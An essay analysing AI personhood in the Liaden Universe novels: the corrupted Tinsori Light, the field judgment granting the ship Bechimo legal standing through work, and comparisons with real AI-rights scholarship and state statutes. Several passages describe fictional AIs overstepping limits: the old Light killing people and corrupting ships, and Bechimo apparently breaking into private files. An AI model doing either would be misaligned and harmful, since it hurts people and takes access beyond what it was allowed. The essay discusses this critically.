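The Uncle wanted to finish what he called the Catalinc Project. Fandom's *Who & Where is The Uncle*, a fan page with chapter references, describes it as an effort to prevent a disaster tied to the station. If the project failed, star systems would vanish and the universe might be partly destroyed. He had Seignur Veeoni born and educated for the work, with all his own memories. One commenter on Lee's blog thinks he was making amends for losing the station to the Enemy.

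The directors of the Lyre Institute wanted to own Tinsori Light. Inki had orders to make the Light see them as friends and then bring it to them, and she suspected the Light's help might let them manufacture gods. They also stole some of Seignur Veeoni's research, but she had deliberately put flaws in the sets of tiles they took.

The Free Ships, by contrast, thought the Uncle was tampering with something beyond him, and that Tolly must reach the old mind before it fully woke, as Disian explains to Hazenthull. Their plan is the most interesting because it treats the Light as a potential student. Tocohl similarly wanted to protect the liberty of a newly woken logic, though she had little idea what the station was like when she took on this task.

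According to commenters on Lee's blog, Tolly and Tocohl "reconfigured" the station, which destroyed the old Light and broke its link with the Enemy's universe. Tocohl took the old Light's place as the station's mind. The station's keepers had been working against the old Light for far longer. Jen Sin had gradually carved out a part of the station that the Light's mind couldn't reach, and had made sure that it no longer controlled the weapons that might fire on ships. Someone shot Inki during these events, and she is dead by the time of Baen's *Repair Dock*, in *Salvage Right*.

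### What makes a logic dangerous

Publishers Weekly attributed the station's corruption to "age and circumstance", which understates the Enemy's role. Design alone doesn't seem to make a logic dangerous in these books, since Tocohl carries an admiral's weapons and is still safe to be around. Damage and isolation can make a logic dangerous, and they nearly did so to Tocohl, but Inki caused both on purpose. In most of these cases, the trouble starts when someone gets inside a mind to own it, as the Enemy did with the station and the directors did with Inki.

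Bad masters don't fully explain the Light's killings, though. It kept killing during Jen Sin's two hundred years, when the sheriekas were not there to give orders. Somebody else had corrupted it, but that made it no less deadly. The Light is the novel's strongest case for fearing logics, and it gives reason to doubt that kindness and a good mentor can reform every logic. Logics fear it too, which is why Jeeves put a safeguard in his own daughter.

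Destroying the Light can still be consistent with defending AI life. People who believe in human rights may kill a murderer to stop a massacre. The keepers had tried for centuries to contain the Light, and had died doing it. Er Thom and Jeeves had both accepted that a logic might have to die if it was a real threat, and the Light had a long record of murder.

The method is more uncomfortable, because "reconfigured" sounds much like "reprogrammed", the ban's euphemism for death. Tocohl had a scan, an explanation and a chance to refuse. None of the commenters mentions anyone offering these to the Light, and perhaps nobody could have, since it shot people for opening a control panel. But if the Enemy did to the station what the directors did to Inki, then the Light was also a victim, and it apparently didn't get the conversation that Inki did.

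According to Fandom's page, a mind called Catalinc Station in *Salvage Right* knows the Uncle by an old name, "the Architect". The name matches his project, which suggests but doesn't prove that part of the station he first built survived the Enemy's version. Nobody enforcing the Complex Logic Laws would have had a reason to look for such a survivor. Stabenow (2023), in *the turtles*, lists a new character, Catie, among the AIs she loves, and reads the sequel as a how-to book on saving a sentient AI from itself.

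## The ruling that gave working AIs legal standing, and what followed

Elsewhere in *Neogenesis*, the starship Bechimo comes to Surebleak with Theo Waitley as his captain. Bechimo is a sane, healthy and well-looked-after logic, but a Scout tries to have him legally condemned for existing.

### The case against Bechimo

Korval's move to Surebleak had split the Scouts. According to a Goodreads reviewer, those who stayed on Liad were hunting Theo and Bechimo to prosecute them under the Complex Logic Laws. The challenger on Surebleak is evidently Captain yos'Thadi, since Theo later dismisses the idea that Val Con ruled as he did just to spite yos'Thadi.

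According to commenters on Lee's blog, the Scout argued in part that Theo was unreliable because she had worked for the Uncle. One commenter said she had worked for him for about five and a half minutes. Theo answered that the Scouts themselves had used the Uncle's machine to treat Win Ton yo'Vala, a Scout who has since joined her crew. A passage from an earlier novel, online at Baen Books, supports her. In it, the Uncle tells Win Ton that he kept him alive "after the Scouts could not" and is now passing him to Bechimo, who might succeed where healers and physicians had failed.

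Theo's retort restores her credibility as a witness but does not answer the charge. An accuser can be a hypocrite and still be right that Bechimo is a logic, which was all a prosecutor had to show under the old law. Win Ton's history reveals more about the law itself, because his best hope of recovery was a ship that his own service was required to destroy.

Commenters report that Val Con's research on Complex Logics surprised and pleased Theo, and that Val Con knew Bechimo's builders had made the AI in response to the Envidaria. One commenter thinks that document would teach Theo how to approach trading. Another worked out from the novel that Bechimo is about 270 years old, much younger than fans had supposed. If his builders did mean him for trade, he was well suited to be the defendant in a ruling based on work.

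Val Con also asked whether Theo and Bechimo were lifemates, a Liaden word for partners joined in mind as well as by marriage, and she said no. The question was reasonable, since the two talk silently in what the books call bond-space, where Bechimo can tell that her blood sugar is low and she ought to eat. In a scene from Baen Books, he studies her pleasure in a maize button, a kind of pastry, through senses he borrows from her and can't fully interpret. One commenter suspected that Theo hadn't understood what Val Con was asking. If she had said yes, he might have ruled instead that Bechimo was protected as a captain's partner, which would have done little for a logic with no human partner.

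### What the ruling provides

Val Con answers the challenge with a field judgment, a ruling that a Scout Commander makes on the spot and sends out through official channels. In two later novels, characters who know the ruling paraphrase its terms.

Claren Liu, the portmaster of Surebleak, reads the ruling in *Accepting the Lance* (2019), the day after Val Con makes it. In the chapter from Baen, she concludes that being a logic "in possession of a good job" makes Bechimo as much a legal entity as his captain. The phrase may be Liu's wording and not Val Con's, since it sounds like a joke on the "single man in possession of a good fortune" in the first line of *Pride and Prejudice*. According to Theo, in another chapter from Baen, Val Con declared Bechimo "a solid citizen who works for his living and benefits the community". In *Salvage Right*, Val Con's cousin Shan describes the judgment as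 concerning Free Logics and other Independent Intelligences in general, and doesn't mention jobs.

These versions could lead to different results. A logic that smuggles weapons has a job but would fail Theo's test, while Shan's wording might cover a logic that has never had a job. Anyone applying the ruling outside Surebleak would need the exact text, and would probably argue about what counts as a benefit and which community has to receive it.

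One great advantage of work as a legal test is that officials can see it. Commander Spode struggled over whether a machine could have a soul, and Er Thom needed long interviews and a Scout's certificate before he would hire Jeeves. A portmaster can find out in an afternoon whether a ship carries cargo and pays its docking fees. A logic with a job also no longer has to pretend to be just a clever program.

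### The first test

The test comes immediately, over something trivial. Theo and Bechimo have left drones in Surebleak's shipping lanes. Liu fines them one cantra, a large sum, and adds two major citations, one lasting a year against Theo's personal licence and one lasting six months against the ship. Because of the citations, Theo and Bechimo will face hazard fees and dangerous-docking charges wherever they go. Ports usually reserve this penalty for offences such as child-stealing and piloting to endanger.

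Liu admits that on any other day she would have fined Theo, reprimanded her and parted from her on good terms. But inspectors from TerraTrade, which rates ports, are on Surebleak deciding whether Liu's port deserves an upgrade, and one of the three has called Clan Korval pirates. Liu needs to show that she doesn't favour the family. When Theo protests that she is a citizen of Delgado and not a member of the clan, Liu replies that she is still family.

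Theo then asks Liu to read the field judgment. While Liu reads, Theo and Bechimo work out an offer in bond-space. On Theo's home world, people who have done something antisocial repay the community with free service. She suggests doing the same here but can't think what service to offer. Bechimo thinks of one, and he sees at once that the work would set a precedent supporting the ruling, which hadn't occurred to Theo.

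Portmaster Liu will have only a voice on the comm to show that she is talking to a ship, and Theo apologises for having to ask her to trust it. Liu reasons that a Scout Commander wouldn't stake his career on a practical joke. After listening to the proposal, she tests the ship by asking whether he is offering free labour against a major citation, and waits for him to lose his temper or recite the whole proposal again. He replies calmly that such an equation "would not balance", and that he wants a chance to redeem his reputation and that of his captain and crew.

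He proposes to remove the most energetic rubbish from the planet's nearspace, map the larger hazards further out, share an updated chart with the port and the Scouts, and help to place weather satellites. Earlier clean-up attempts had failed through human error. Because the offence was littering, the offer suits the Liaden idea of Balance well.

Liu is tempted to agree on the spot but decides to consult her advisory board first. As she closes the connection she says, without meaning to, "He's…really a person." The courteous voice she had liked from the start is weak evidence of personhood. Bechimo gave her better evidence by answering a hostile question on its merits and never claiming to be innocent. In a later chapter, "suddenly legal Complex Logics" are one of several problems giving her a headache.

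The port accepts the offer, and the work soon looks ordinary. In a chapter published by Baen, the crew divides up the first report to Liu. Bechimo writes the technical sections and shares lead authorship with Theo, because the port fined them both. Bechimo and the pilot Clarence O'Berin have already found signs of two unreported meteor streams in old incident records. Win Ton suggests inviting TerraTrade to search its own archives too, which would let the inspectors notice that Surebleak is tidying up.

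The case is only a partial victory for equal treatment. Bechimo's first act as a legal entity is to work without pay to reduce a penalty that Liu would not normally have imposed. Val Con defends Liu on the ground that TerraTrade can live with a strict portmaster, but a lax one would discredit the whole rating process. He also proposes checking the port's log to see whether other ships were treated more leniently. Theo gives that job to Bechimo and tells him to try legitimate channels "before you…get creative", because she knows he can break any encryption. He answers as though he had never opened a private file. A sceptic could fairly point out that Bechimo, one day into his citizenship, already has a habit of breaking into other people's records. The ruling does at least let Liu fine or cite him for it, whereas the old law offered only what she considered death.

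### A slow change and a strained bond

In a chapter from Baen Books, Theo tells Bechimo that he ought never to have to hide his nature again. Bechimo, more cautious, says the bargain with the port may spread word of the ruling, but change will take "quite a lot of time". Theo agrees and expects some setbacks. She thinks her brother ruled as he did because he wants AIs to become fully part of society, and that he took the first chance that came. She doesn't know why he wants this, and the question makes her uneasy.

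Bechimo is worried too. That morning Val Con had invited Theo to join a new extended family, and she had accepted without asking Bechimo, her ship. He tells her that the two of them are a bonded pair and that she has put another allegiance between them: "We are no longer we when you are them." Theo replies that she has always been Val Con's sister, and that nothing can threaten the bond. To prove it, she asks whether he could leave her and take another captain, and treats his answer as settling the matter. Her argument doesn't satisfy him, and he goes back to calling her "Captain" in a voice that sounds like a recording.

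Theo's argument in the quarrel works only if Bechimo can't leave, which the word "job" hides. His builders thought a bonded pair was the best design, so they chose his kind of work and how closely he would be tied to a captain before he was awake to object. He plainly loves his crew, and says so with a passion that startles Theo. But a labour inspector would worry about a human employee who could never change employers, however happy he seemed, because the ability to quit is one of the few protections workers have always had. Theo doesn't exploit Bechimo and doesn't want another ship, but the ruling, by any account of it, does nothing to stop a worse captain from exploiting him.

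### Tocohl's unwanted post

By the time of *Salvage Right*, Tocohl is running the station at Tinsori Light, whose old mind is dead. Any portmaster would think it a good job, but she would rather not have it. When Theo assumes that Tocohl has become the station, Bechimo explains, in a chapter from Baen, that Tocohl administers the systems and is no more the station than its human light keeper is. He has talked with her and found her ambivalent, though determined to do her duty. B. Joyita, the AI who serves as Bechimo's communications officer, thinks it would be better if she weren't in this situation. Tocohl herself says, in an excerpt from Baen, that Jeeves designed her to be an independent generalist. Joyita tells her that this makes her a Scout, even though it was the Scouts' job to hunt logics.

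Her colleagues take her wishes seriously. She refuses the cramped space that housed the old mind, so Seignur Veeoni, the Uncle's sister, finds a better place for the new core in the station's plans. Tolly argues that the station needn't have a mind at all. He doesn't want to push anyone into a role they aren't sure of, because "duty only carries so much weight", and he thinks a station run by someone who isn't a station at heart would end in disaster. Readers report that a new mind, Catalinc Station, eventually takes over and frees her.

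That conversation, in a chapter from Baen, also discusses most fully whether the ruling will last. Seignur Veeoni says that stations are rarely sentient because of the old laws, and that the judgment has made sentience a matter of preference. She adds that a sentient station known to belong to Korval would be a strong political statement. Tocohl warns that the judgment "may not stand", since the Scouts have yet to review it. Tolly is sure that it will. He says the Free Ships have wanted this for a long time and will come forward and make themselves so useful that nobody will be able to reverse the judgment by the time it is reviewed.

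Tolly is probably right about the politics. Once a dozen ports depend on logics for debris clearance or rescue work, a reviewing officer would have to explain to those ports why the service must end. But his plan puts most of the risk on the ships, which have survived by staying out of sight and must show themselves to become useful. If the Scouts overturn the ruling early, every ship that trusted it will have given its name and position to the people who hunt it. In his letter, which appears in a chapter from Baen Books, Shan expects the station to become a stop for ships that have kept to the edges of space. It would at least give them somewhere friendly to show themselves first.

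Shan's letter also shows that old habits linger among friends of the logics. To get company for Tocohl, he asks the Carresens-Denobli family for the kindness of their ship Disian. Although he speaks warmly of Disian and her many friends, and Liaden families make similar arrangements for their human members, he seems to have asked the family before asking Disian herself.

### Where a good job falls short

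The ruling gives both sides something to lose, because Surebleak gets safer lanes from Bechimo and Bechimo gets a reputation that further mischief would damage.

Having a job does not make an AI safe. Admiral Bunter was doing his job when the people he guarded came to fear him. The old Tinsori Light repaired ships and used the repairs to corrupt them. Theo's version of the ruling would exclude the Light, since nobody could say that it benefited the community, but an official who checked only whether it had a job might have approved it.

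The same test works against logics that have done nothing wrong. Disian, in "Wise Child", had only recently woken and had already been stolen, and she had no crew or work record to show a court. If the Lyre Institute had broken her, it could have sent her on errands and presented her as a working ship. Tocohl could not work for anyone while Inki held her in silence. A rule that rewards employment may therefore favour the captor over the captive, unless someone also asks whether the logic agreed to the job.

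Losing a job is just as dangerous. If standing depends on work, an employer who dismisses a logic may expose it to the old penalty again, and a logic that knows this will tolerate a lot to keep its job. Liu, by contrast, would still have the right to walk through her own port if she lost her office.

Val Con's defenders can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that he was judging one ship, that the ship had a job, and that a judge can decide the case at hand and leave harder ones to others. Bechimo was close to the easiest defendant anyone could have found. Starting with an easy case is sensible, provided that the Scouts who review the judgment don't limit it to AIs like Bechimo.

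The Scout Commander's own position is harder to defend. He is the half-brother of Theo, Bechimo's captain, and had broken the old law himself by sheltering Jeeves and Tocohl. Liu notes drily that he is "coincidentally" also one of the most powerful people on his planet, and Theo tells him that it was convenient to know someone who could make such a ruling. A Liaden might answer that melant'i keeps the roles apart and that he judged as a Scout, not as a brother, but he stood to gain in both roles. An ordinary court would have asked him to step aside. The ruling may be right on its merits, but Scouts on Liad could still see it as a family favour.

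Those Scouts matter because the ruling has to be accepted on other worlds. Liu obeys it because it came through proper channels, but she works in the town where the judge lives. Jen Sin, the light keeper, recalls that being an independent logic used to break dozens of laws. One officer's judgment has to override all of them, on worlds that owe Korval nothing. Bounty hunters are even less likely to read the ruling closely. When Theo doubts that the people hunting Bechimo would notice a change in her family status, Val Con agrees that they find the fine print a challenge.

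### Comparisons with real law and scholarship

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make a related case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They model humans and an AI with different goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept the peace. They argue that a right not to be harmed would change little on its own. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs would let the two sides make small trades over a long period, and each would then lose future gains by attacking. Bechimo's bargain with the port looks much like one of those trades. But Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights first, so that an AI could find work and keep what it earned, whereas Val Con's ruling grants standing to a logic that already has work. A leading objection is that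 trade keeps the peace only while each side needs the other, and a sufficiently capable AI might need nothing that humans could sell it. Bechimo's builders avoided that problem by making a ship that needs a captain, though this limits his freedom somewhat.

Real law has moved in the opposite direction. American law treats an AI system as a product or a piece of property, and some states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed a statute in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with one that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for things including AI, land, plants and bodies of water. These statutes are far milder than the Complex Logic Laws because they don't make it a crime to build an AI or to be one. But they would still block a ruling like Val Con's, because an official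 in Utah could not treat Bechimo as a legal person no matter how good his job was.
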